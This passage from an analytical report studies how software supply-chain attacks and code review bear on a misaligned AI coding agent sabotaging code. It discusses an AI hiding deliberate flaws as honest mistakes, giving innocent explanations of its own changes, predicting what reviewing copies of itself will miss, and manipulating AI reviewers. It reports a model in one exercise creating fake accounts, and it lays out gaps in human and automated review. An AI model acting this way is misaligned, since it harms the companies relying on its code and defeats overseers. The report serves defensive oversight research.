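| cPGuard (2026) | Delivery | Access key to the update storage; any check by customers' servers | About 2,950 servers | Up to 12 hours | The maker, OPSSHIELD; sign unclear |

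In four of the five cases, someone outside the company or project noticed the attack first. In the fifth, cPGuard's maker found it. No check in a producer's own pipeline is known to have stopped any of the five attacks, although one in cPGuard's pipeline may have alerted its maker afterwards.

Planned checks helped in two cases. FireEye's staff routinely monitored logins, and ManageEngine's software is designed to record unusual behaviour. But both monitored customers' accounts and machines rather than the updates themselves, so they detected only what the attackers did after the update had arrived. Freund's discovery depended more on luck, since he needed a quiet machine for his measurements and was curious enough to investigate a half-second delay.

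These cases include only attacks that got past the pipeline's checks. An attack that a reviewer or a signature check stops never becomes a compromised update, and usually nobody hears of it. The cases therefore show which attacks the checks miss but not what share of all attacks they miss, so they aren't evidence that the checks are useless.

Most of the checks failed because the attacker had met the conditions they tested. Jia Tan really was a maintainer, SolarWinds really did sign the file, and the AOMEI files really did come from AOMEI's server. Other cases from 2026 follow this pattern. SC Media's *DAEMON Tools installers compromised in new supply chain attack* describes harmful installers of a disk-image program that came from the official website with valid signatures. In August an attacker diverted internet traffic meant for the maker of Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual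 servers, to deliver a harmful update. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* explains that the attacker had obtained a technically valid certificate for the company's web addresses, so customers' connections showed no warning.

In all five cases, an earlier warning failed to expose the compromise. The memory tool reported errors in XZ Utils, the Justice Department asked SolarWinds about odd traffic, ransomware appeared on machines with M.E.Doc, ManageEngine warned AOMEI, and cPGuard banned its attacker. The people who received these warnings usually had a more ordinary explanation, and such explanations are usually right.

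In XZ Utils, the attacker supplied the ordinary explanation for the symptoms. The same could easily happen with AI. On a team like Claude Code's, where the model handles bug reports as well as writing code, the model that investigates a strange slowdown might be the one that caused it. A company could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by having a person or an unrelated model investigate unexplained symptoms in code its main model wrote.

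### The cases nobody found

Researchers can only count compromised updates that somebody discovered, so the known cases overrepresent those that were easier to notice.

Public lists of compromised updates can greatly understate the share of quiet attacks. Suppose there were 100 noisy attacks and 100 quiet ones, and defenders found 90 of the noisy ones and 5 of the quiet ones. A reader of the public list would conclude that about one attack in twenty is quiet, when the true share is half. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real detection rate for quiet attacks, because that would require counting the attacks that nobody found.

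Attackers have some control over how noticeable they are, because nothing odd happens on the machines they leave alone. M.E.Doc's backdoor sat on its victims' computers for ten weeks, and investigators found it only after the attackers used it destructively. The SolarWinds attackers ignored most of the customers they could have broken into. In the DAEMON Tools case, the bad installers affected machines in more than 100 countries, but Kaspersky saw the attackers send further harmful programs to only a dozen machines. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* describes attackers who controlled the text editor's update channel but altered the responses only for selected users.

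Accidental flaws also vary in how easily they are noticed. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed its customers' computers, so they knew at once. Security holes usually have no such obvious effect. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, which much of the internet used for encryption, was in public releases for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. The Shellshock flaw in Bash, a basic component of most Linux systems, lasted about 25 years. Both flaws were accidents in code that anyone could read. A deliberate hole of the same kind could presumably last at least as long.

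The typical time to discovery is also longer than the times in the table suggest, perhaps much longer, because the table includes only attacks that someone has found. Attacks that take longer to discover are more likely to be missing. For example, the table can't yet include an attack from 2024 that will take ten years to discover.

Even the records of known cases are incomplete. Google's investigators thought AOMEI's attackers had probably tampered with the files on other occasions that nobody saw. A company that finds a problem in its own pipeline may also keep quiet about it. AOMEI confirmed the attack after two outside firms had published reports, and by 20 October it had not notified the infected customers, according to Martin and Greig.

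The selection effect is worse in one respect for sabotage by an AI, because a sabotaged change can pass for a mistake even after someone investigates it. A stolen key or a second phone on an account is clearly the work of an intruder once someone looks into it. A case of AI sabotage gets on the list only if somebody finds the flaw and also recognises it as deliberate. The absence of known cases is therefore weaker evidence against subtle sabotage than against crude, large-scale sabotage, which would probably have caused symptoms that somebody traced.

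### How far XZ Utils resembles an AI author

Of the five cases, XZ Utils is the closest model for a misaligned AI that writes code. Jia Tan was an authorised contributor whose other work was useful, and the harmful change arrived as part of a normal release. Better security for the build server, the update server or the keys might have kept out the attackers in the other four cases, who were intruders, but it would not have stopped a contributor who already had access.

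An AI coding agent gains trust differently from human attackers. Jia Tan needed 28 months and apparently the help of several fake accounts to get into a position to release the backdoor. Most attackers don't have that patience and take over access that someone else has earned. In the axios case, they tricked a maintainer into giving up control of an account and published malicious versions of a component with more than 100 million downloads a week, and the registry removed those versions within three hours, according to Google Cloud. An AI coding agent needs neither approach, because the company that installs it gives it the right to propose changes on the first day.

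XZ Utils is the only one of the five cases in which a trusted author did the harm, and most of the other cases from 2026 involved hijacked delivery or stolen accounts. Attacks by trusted authors may be rare because they take a person years of work, or they may be more common than they look and hard to find. The record fits both explanations. If the effort required has kept them rare, the record offers little reassurance about AI, for which that effort is close to zero.

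Jia Tan's backdoor was in one program, but copies of a single AI model may write code for thousands of companies on the same day. If the model tends to sabotage some kinds of work, it could do so at all of these companies, and each would see only the sabotage in its own code.

Working at that scale should also make a saboteur easier to catch. Suppose that each sabotaged change has a 5% chance of being found and recognised as sabotage. If each detection is independent of the others, the chance that 100 such changes all go undetected is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. A model that sabotaged code often would then almost certainly be exposed somewhere, and one discovery would give every customer a reason to recheck the model's other work. Independence is doubtful, however, because copies of one model are likely to hide things in similar ways, and a reviewer or test that misses one change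 may well miss them all. The calculation also gives little reassurance about a model that sabotages code very rarely, or only in a few important places.

In other ways, the XZ Utils case makes the AI problem look harder than it is. Jia Tan controlled the releases and could hide part of the backdoor from anyone reviewing the source. A coding agent that can only propose changes has to put the whole backdoor in the diff. The University of Minnesota researchers who sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel in 2020 are a better match, because they had no special rights and had to get their patches past a reviewer.

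Jia Tan also followed one plan for more than two years, and there is little sign that current models do anything like this. In the AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts, the same trick that Jia Tan's supporters used, but without years of useful work beforehand. A model that is merely reckless about finishing its task is more likely to resemble the attacker in the cPGuard case, who took whatever credentials they could reach and went from first probe to fake update in about ten hours. Companies that give their coding agents access to build servers or update storage should therefore study the delivery cases as closely as XZ Utils.

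## Human review of code changes

Most later checks do not re-examine the approved source, so the person who reads a coding agent's diff may be the only one with a real chance to stop a sabotaged change.

### What a reviewer sees

A review page shows the author's description of the change, the old and new lines of code (the diff), the results of the automated tests, and any comments from other people or AI reviewers. The reviewer can approve the change, ask for corrections, or comment without deciding. Reviewers can usually tell from the diff what the change does, but it is hard to tell what else the change affects.

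In the photo program, the two added lines stop a crash but also let undated photos skip the size check. If that check is in another file and runs only after the program has found a date, the diff shows only two sensible lines about dates. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to open the other file or already know how the two parts fit together.

This happens with honest mistakes too. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people normally viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. Another developer's team often had several interdependent changes open at once, so nobody could tell from any single diff what the merged program would do.

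The page also shows who wrote the change, which affects how reviewers judge it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to rate four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's rank and use of AI. The engineers rated the same code as slightly less secure when the label named a junior author instead of a very senior one. Labeling the author as having used AI made no measurable difference.

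Code written by an AI agent often reaches review under the name of the engineer who ran the agent, so reviewers may trust it too much if that engineer is senior. Reviewers also rely on an author's past work, which is how Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils. One developer told Newman and colleagues that this habit no longer works, and that every change now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code".

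### How often people find planted flaws

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has called code review probably the most effective way to find security flaws early. In experiments, though, reviewers miss many flaws.

In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application that had seven known ones, all of common types. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so part of their success may have come from flagging more code.

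Those developers knew they were looking for security problems, but most reviewers don't have that in mind. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people, most of them professional programmers, a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The instructions did not mention security. Each participant saw one of two planted flaws, both failures to check user input. In one, the program put the user's text straight into a database command, a textbook mistake. In the other, it accepted a quantity without checking the limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number.

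The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Even then, 60 of the 146 never found it.

A year later, some of the same researchers tested whether it helps to ask for a security review from the start. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 participants reviewed a 160-line change that registered new users for a web service. The change had two flaws. It could write a user's password into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some participants got ordinary instructions, while others learned that the researchers were interested in security.

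| Experiment | Planted flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found when asked to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | User's text put into a database command | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%), counting both attempts |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Quantity accepted without limits | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%), counting both attempts |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Password written to an error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
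| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Passwords protected with MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Two further groups in the 2022 experiment also received a security checklist, but did no better than people who had only been asked to look for security problems. Even a short checklist tailored to the change didn't help. The request itself made the difference, and making it takes almost no effort. But it might work less well in a real job, where the same reminder would appear on every change and people would soon stop noticing it.

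Several participants who missed a flaw said they had been concentrating on how readable or well organised the code was. One had assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". Reviewers have more reason to assume this at a company with many checks.

People wrote all of these flaws, and the researchers chose them partly because they expected reviewers to be able to recognise them. Before the 2022 experiment, two security engineers tried the task and both found both flaws. Everything needed to spot each flaw was also in the change itself, unlike the size check in the photo program. Sabotage would probably be harder to find, because it could be designed to be hard to recognise and could depend on code outside the change. However, the participants were volunteers who did not know the program and lost nothing by missing a flaw, so a reviewer who has worked on the code for years should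 do better.

In a newer experiment, Butler and colleagues used code with planted bugs, but they measured opinions of the code and its author and did not publish detection rates. Some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one. Nobody appears to have published a comparable detection rate for flaws that an AI planted to get past a human reviewer.

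Review catches some security flaws in practice. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) covers 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identifies 413 vulnerable changes, about one in 650. That count doesn't measure how many flaws the reviewers missed.

### More code for each reviewer

Reviewers now have much more to read than the participants in these experiments did. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person at Meta had 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise.

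If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51), and reviewers who spend the same total time reading as before have about a third as long for each line. The figures may not cover exactly the same changes, because the line count includes only changes that people merged. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours also fell, and some large groups at Meta had thousands of changes waiting.

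In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, when the company approached its target. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

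The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and fixes after merging did not become more common. This is good evidence that lighter review did not let through many more obvious mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because a company only undoes or fixes a change after somebody notices a problem.

Reviewers may also grow used to an agent's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public projects in 2025. They gave approval in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approvals of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the change.

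Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than a reasoned increase in trust does, but they could not rule out that the agents' code had improved. Reviewers could miss sabotage under either explanation. If an agent's code is sound 999 times out of 1,000, a reviewer who has learned to trust it is right nearly every time but still likely to approve the exception.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of public projects in which many agent-written pull requests got no human review, and the people involved often guided the agent instead of inspecting its code.

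The best evidence on reviewers' own views comes from Newman and colleagues, who followed their interviews with a survey that drew 2,590 responses at the same company. Of those asked, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. About 35% said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Developers who submit code also put pressure on reviewers. One developer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

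Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards broader questions, such as whether the design is right and what the change is for. That may be a good use of their time in general, but a security hole can be only one or two lines long, and a reviewer thinking about the design may not read those lines closely.

Respondents also reported more authors who couldn't explain their own changes. Reviewers used to learn something by asking why a line was there, but one interviewee now hears that the AI wrote it and the author didn't change it. Another interviewee said that AI tends to add code nobody asked for, and that when asked, authors often say they didn't mean to include it. Unexplained lines lose their value as a warning sign when so many honest changes contain them.

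These are self-reports from one company, and only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, but they fit the records from the other companies. Respondents who used AI to help with reviews mostly thought their reviews had become better and faster, but they had no less trouble keeping up. They may have turned to AI because they were already overloaded.

### Deciding what people should read

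A company can have people read every change, or only the risky ones. It can also require a second reviewer, or a senior engineer's approval whenever AI helped write the code.

If people review every change, nobody has to guess where sabotage might be. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from OWASP and from Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, require human review of every change. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research from before coding agents which found that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. If the number of lines per developer triples, as it may have at Meta, reviewing them with the same care would take 31% to 47% of developers' hours. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) says developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. A company that requires review of every change but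 doesn't give developers enough time for it will probably get approvals from people who haven't read the code.

Many companies will therefore want human reviewers to spend their limited time only on the changes most likely to cause serious damage. Rachel Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls this "review by exception" in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026). Her examples include changes that cross a security boundary, could affect many users, or leave the team unsure. Meta has a similar system that approves many low-risk changes automatically.

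A model that predicts trouble from past incidents learns where honest mistakes occur, so it may miss sabotage, which need not look risky. A company can partly make up for this by also reviewing a random sample of the changes it classes as low-risk. Suppose that reviewers read 5% of these and, having been asked to look for security problems, catch 46% of the flaws in the changes they read. A single sabotaged change in the low-risk group would then have a 2.3% chance of discovery. If an AI model made 100 such changes, reviewers would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one, assuming independent detections. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a model that sabotages often, but a very poor one against a single well-chosen change.

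Requiring two reviewers roughly doubles the reading time. If each has a 21% chance of finding a flaw and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it rises to 38%. The actual gain is likely to be smaller, because a flaw that is hard for one reviewer to find is usually hard for the other, and each may rely on the other to be careful. Braz and colleagues cite mixed evidence from real projects. Some studies linked extra reviewers to better security, but one study of the Chromium browser project did not.

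Explicitly asking reviewers to look for security problems also helps more than adding a second reviewer. For the password flaw in the 2022 experiment, two independent reviewers with ordinary instructions would have had about a 6% chance of finding it, while one reviewer who had been asked to look for security problems had a 46% chance. Two reviewers who had been asked would have had about a 71% chance. It makes sense for a company to change its instructions before paying for more reviewers.

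There is still a good case for requiring two reviewers when an agent wrote the code. The usual rule that someone other than the author must approve a change assumes that the author understands it. If an engineer submits an agent's work without reading it and a colleague approves it, only one person has looked at the code, and perhaps not closely. Requiring approval from two people who did not run the agent would add a second reader. The extra review is probably worth the delay for code that handles logins, encryption or updates.

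Requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes is meant to ensure that someone who knows how the parts of the program fit together is accountable for the result. That knowledge should help most with effects that the diff doesn't show. But senior engineers are few, and Laycock warns that sending every line to them creates a new bottleneck. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of changes carried an AI label by April 2026, so such a rule would have covered nearly everything. It also depends on developers disclosing that they used AI.

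Seniority may be the wrong criterion for choosing approvers. Edmundson and colleagues found that experience did not reliably make people better at finding flaws. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who often reviewed code and who thought about security when writing their own did better. A company could choose approvers for those habits, whatever their rank. It should also expect other reviewers to be less careful once they see a senior colleague's approval, given how engineers responded to rank in the study by Butler and colleagues.

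### Should people stop reviewing code?

Some companies have already stopped using human review. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", Newman and colleagues report. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, made the fullest case for doing so in June 2026. He argues that agents can now do everything review is supposed to do, more cheaply and at least as well as people. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

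Monperrus argues that people are bad at finding deep errors. They comment mostly on style and small improvements, and they approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes its tests. Agents, meanwhile, have become good at review. They can read the whole file, the tests, the history and the documentation at once, and studies have rated their comments as comparable to those of trained reviewers. In this view, human review delays every change while finding fewer and fewer problems that agents miss. The paper contains no new experiment, so its argument depends on how well the older evidence applies.

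Much of this applies to sabotage as well as to mistakes. If reviewers with ordinary instructions find a logged password 3% of the time, their approval offers very little protection against someone who is trying to hide a flaw. An agent that reads the surrounding files also has a better chance than a hurried person of noticing that the photo program now skips its size check.

The claim that agents can take over review is harder to apply to sabotage, because a saboteur can plan around the reviewer, and a model can probably predict what a copy of itself will miss better than what an unfamiliar person will miss. Monperrus accepts that the model writing the code and the model reviewing it may share blind spots, and suggests using several different models and specialised security reviewers. He also concedes that a change can contain text written to manipulate an AI reviewer, and that nobody has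 fully solved this problem.

Monperrus would have people step in on ordinary changes only when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. This depends on the reviewing agent being honest about what it finds. If the same misaligned model both writes and reviews the code, it may report no uncertainty, and no person would see the change. Human review helps against sabotage mainly because a fault in the model does not also affect the person. A person who approves without reading adds little protection, so Monperrus has a stronger case against hasty approval than against human review itself.

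Houck, who studies developers' productivity, defends review by arguing that it has always done more than find defects. He says it also spreads knowledge of the code, teaches junior engineers how experienced ones think, and gives a team a shared sense of ownership. He reports that developers want AI to flag problems and handle routine checks, but not to merge changes on its own or take final responsibility for them.

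Holding a person responsible for a code change gives them a reason to review it carefully, and a company can't hold a model responsible in the same way. But this prevents sabotage only if the reviewer has the time and skill to find it. An engineer who must approve thousands of lines a day has little chance of stopping a bad change, but will still be blamed for it.

Shared knowledge of a program may help protect it against sabotage. Someone who understands how the program should behave can more easily notice when it starts to behave oddly, even months after a harmful change got through. One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues was reluctant to automate review because it was their main way of keeping up with what was happening in the product.

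Laycock, in a reply to Houck, wants the same benefits but thinks review comes too late to provide them. She would have team members design the software together and work in pairs, so that they understand a change before anyone writes it. "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs," she writes. This could help against sabotage too, since a reviewer who took part in the design knows roughly what the change should contain and can question anything extra. It would not help a reviewer find a harmful detail inside code that the design called for.

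Monperrus responds to the loss of knowledge by arguing that agents can explain each change in more detail than a busy colleague would. This is often true for honest code. But if the model that wrote a sabotaged change also explains it, the explanation will presumably describe the change's innocent purpose and leave out the sabotage. Among respondents whom Newman and colleagues asked how they used AI in reviews, 79% used it to understand changes or guide their attention. A reviewer who wants an independent view should read the diff before the summary, and get the summary from a model that did not write the code.

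## Automated tests and AI reviewers

Most projects run automated checks on a change before anyone reads it, and some companies now merge changes that only machines have checked. The quality of automated checks doesn't drop as agents write more code, so a company can run them on every change. How well they protect against sabotage depends on what each one is designed to detect.

### Tests, static analysis and AI reviewers

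A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author expected, so it catches harmful behaviour only if somebody has written down what should happen instead. The two-line fix passes the photo program's tests because none of them opens an undated picture of a forbidden size. Many teams track coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. The fix would have full coverage because one test opens an undated picture of an allowed size and runs both new lines, but that test never checks what those lines skip.

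An author who writes both the code and its tests can leave the same gap in both, so *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats any tests that arrive with a change as untrusted. A project's existing tests may not help much either. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that existing tests did not help AI reviewers catch flaws that other AI agents had planted.

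Static analysis tools read source code without running it and look for known dangerous patterns, such as a user's text going straight into a database command. They would probably catch that textbook mistake, which 28 of 80 people missed at first in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. But when a change leaves out a check it needed, the tool may have no suspicious line to match. Chen and colleagues ran CodeQL, a static analysis tool, on 21 changes with known security flaws, and it identified none of the flaws.

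Even simple patterns get through if projects don't run the right tools or if they ignore the results. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) looked for passwords and other credentials left in agent-assisted changes to public projects. Existing automated and human checks had missed 81.1% of these credentials. People, rather than agents, had added about two thirds of them.

An AI reviewer works more like a human one, in that it tries to figure out what a change is for and whether the code does anything else. Many AI reviewers can also open other files and run the program, so one could follow the photo program's size check into the file that contains it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could search the whole codebase and run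 code.

### How Meta merges changes without a human reviewer

Meta combines all of these checks in a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues describe in detail.

RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible, under rules that depend on who or what wrote it. Some changes come from a fixed script that, for example, replaces an old function throughout the codebase. Once engineers have approved the script, its changes need no individual review. AI agents work from standing instructions called runbooks. A runbook qualifies only if, over the past 60 days, its changes caused no production incidents (failures in a live service) and people rarely rejected or reverted (undid) them. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Engineers' own changes can qualify too, but open-source code and code that affects financial reporting cannot.

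Next, a machine-learning model gives the change a Diff Risk Score, which estimates the chance that it will cause an incident. Changes from trusted runbooks can continue if they are among the safest 50%. Other AI-written changes normally have to be in the safest 20%, and engineers' changes in the safest 5%. Each part of Meta can set its own limits, and one has effectively turned this step off for changes by bots.

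An AI reviewer then checks whether every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and looks for warning signs such as logic errors and security holes. It accepts the change only if it finds no warning sign and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Otherwise the change goes to a human reviewer.

After final rule-based checks, the change can land, which is Meta's word for merging. Changes by bots wait for a set period first so a person can reject them. An engineer whose change passes can merge it at once and have a colleague review it later. If the change meets stricter rules, nobody has to review it.

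By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. People reverted the changes it reviewed one third as often as other changes, and production incidents were one fiftieth as common. This is good evidence that Meta can find a large group of changes that rarely break anything, but it doesn't show how much sabotage RADAR would catch.

The main problem is that RADAR picks the low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at less than a tenth of the flagged changes' rate, even without any review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, so they can't separate the effect of the checks from the effect of this selection.

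The risk score, like any model trained on past incidents, may also miss sabotage. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes how Meta trained models on labelled past changes to predict which new ones would cause serious incidents. According to Meta (2025), the resulting score helped engineers keep merging code during sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping season. A change that quietly lets an attacker in may never cause an incident, so it might not show up in RADAR's results either.

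Some of RADAR's rules would still hinder a saboteur. The AI reviewer's safe categories limit what a change can do, and the daily limits restrict how many changes a bad runbook can land. Meta also keeps out runbooks with "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter the test system unsupervised. The 60-day record is weaker protection, because it measures only the problems people noticed. Jia Tan's useful early patches to XZ Utils would presumably have earned a good record too. A runbook's record also reflects the model that did the work, so it would make sense to restart the 60 days whenever the model changes.

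### AI reviewers in daily use

Anthropic's AI review is used more widely than Meta's system but has less authority. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced Code Review, a tool the company already ran on nearly every change to its own code. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank what remains by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average.

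Before Anthropic adopted Code Review, 16% of its changes received substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. Anthropic left the approval of changes to people rather than to Code Review, although by July the Claude Code team relied on Claude's review alone for some outer parts of its product.

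Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The actual false-alarm rate may be higher, because engineers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. The figure also counts comments rather than changes.

Anthropic later tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. That would have been a real improvement, since the checks of the time had missed all of those bugs. But the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds, even though nobody had tried to hide them. The published result also doesn't include how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged.

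OpenAI deliberately gave up some detection in its AI reviewer to reduce false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so a tool that finds slightly less can protect them better. This tradeoff is sensible for ordinary bugs but a harder choice for sabotage, because the subtle, uncertain findings that such a reviewer does not report may include the most important ones.

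### Tests with planted flaws

Several teams have planted flaws in code and counted how many the AI reviewers caught. In the largest of these tests, Yang and colleagues had six AI models plant 1,088 working security flaws in 14 open-source libraries. Three AI reviewers then tried to find and repair them. A flaw counted as caught only if an attack that worked before the review failed afterwards. The reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of the flaws.

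People did much worse in the experiments described earlier, but the results are only roughly comparable. The AI reviewers were looking specifically for exploitable memory errors, while many of the human participants did not know that security mattered.

The AI reviewers did worse when they had more to read. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 90% of the same 143 flaws when it was given only the relevant changes, and 80% when those were mixed in with the project's other recent changes. In real use, the relevant changes aren't picked out in advance, so 80% is the more realistic figure.

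GPT-6-Sol had the best overall result, but in 79 of the 100 cases that it missed, it rejected the change and then repaired the wrong code. A company that discarded every rejected change would have avoided those 79 flaws. However, in about nine out of ten of these cases, the reviewer's report never mentioned the planted code. It seems to have rejected the change for some other reason, so it may also reject many harmless changes. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often it did so.

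Chen and colleagues included both harmful and innocent changes. They rebuilt most of the harmful changes from real security flaws, and paired many of them with a corrected version that a good reviewer should accept. They tested PRGuard, a reviewer they designed, with two models, and ran the commercial product CodeRabbit on a smaller set of changes.

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful changes caught or blocked | Innocent changes blocked |
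|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yang and colleagues | 85% | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yang and colleagues | 88% | Not measured |
| GPT-6-Sol | Yang and colleagues | 91% | Not measured |
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | Chen and colleagues | 43 of 63 (68%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro | Chen and colleagues | 49 of 63 (78%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| CodeRabbit | Chen and colleagues | 24 of 31 (77%) | 0 of 6 |

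CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 harmful changes it reviewed but identified the real flaw in only 16. An engineer who fixed only the problems it reported in the other blocked changes would have left the flaw in place. In seven of the 31 cases, the evidence was outside the files that the change touched, as with the photo program's size check, and CodeRabbit identified none of those flaws.

*PRWeaver* (2026) reports somewhat lower detection, between 51% and 79%, for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot reviewers running on older or cheaper models. These tests use different flaws and rules, so their results don't show which reviewer is best. Together they suggest that a good AI reviewer catches most planted flaws but misses between about a tenth and a half of them.

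The best false-alarm figures come from Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes one of the company's products, an AI reviewer that looks specifically for malicious changes. Its first version wrongly flagged more than 10% of innocent changes. Over six months, Datadog improved the instructions and added more examples, which reduced this rate to below 0.03%. The published accuracy figures imply that the tool caught at least 87% of the malicious changes in its test set.

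The 0.03% figure probably depends on most changes being ordinary and harmless. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, a follow-up by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, reports 17 false alarms on 690 test changes, or about 2.5%. They then added a second stage, in which a stronger model investigates whatever a cheaper one flags, and the false alarms fell to zero. However, a test of that size can't rule out a true rate of around 0.4%.

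The attacks Datadog describes also tend to be blatant, such as code that sends passwords to an outside address. A sabotaged change that resembles an honest mistake would give this kind of reviewer much less evidence of an attack.

### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter because sabotage is presumably rare. Suppose one change in 100,000 is sabotaged, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of sabotaged changes and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 changes, it will flag about 1,000 innocent ones and, on average, 0.9 sabotaged ones. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged changes will be sabotaged, even though the reviewer classifies about 99% of all changes correctly.

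Nobody knows the real rate of sabotage, so one sabotaged change in 100,000 is only an illustration. The volume is realistic, since Datadog handles nearly 10,000 changes a week, or 100,000 in about ten weeks. The table shows what its engineers would face at different false-alarm rates, assuming a 90% detection rate.

| Innocent changes flagged | False alarms per week | False alarms per 100,000 changes | Chance that an alarm is real |
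|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.03% | 3 | 30 | 1 in 34 |

If the reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate caught every sabotaged change instead of 90% of them, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 1,000. Reducing false alarms raises that chance far more, but it isn't easy. According to the 2026 paper *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, more elaborate instructions can make a model find fault with correct code, so companies have reason to test each new set of instructions on innocent changes as well as harmful ones.

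A reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate is still useful because it lets people read 1,000 changes closely instead of 100,000, and those 1,000 contain 90% of the sabotage. Keeping people attentive is difficult, though. Someone who has dismissed several hundred false alarms will be inclined to dismiss the next alarm too, just as people found ordinary explanations for the early warnings about XZ Utils and SolarWinds.

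Engineers may stay more attentive if they look for security holes in general rather than for sabotage. In the older open-source data, about one change in 650 was vulnerable, which would mean roughly 150 accidental flaws in 100,000 changes. If the reviewer caught those at the same 90% rate, about one alarm in eight would lead to a worthwhile fix. Engineers would have a reason to keep reading the alarms, and the sabotaged change would probably get fixed along with the rest. But they might mistake the sabotage for another accident and never suspect its author.

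### When the same model writes and reviews

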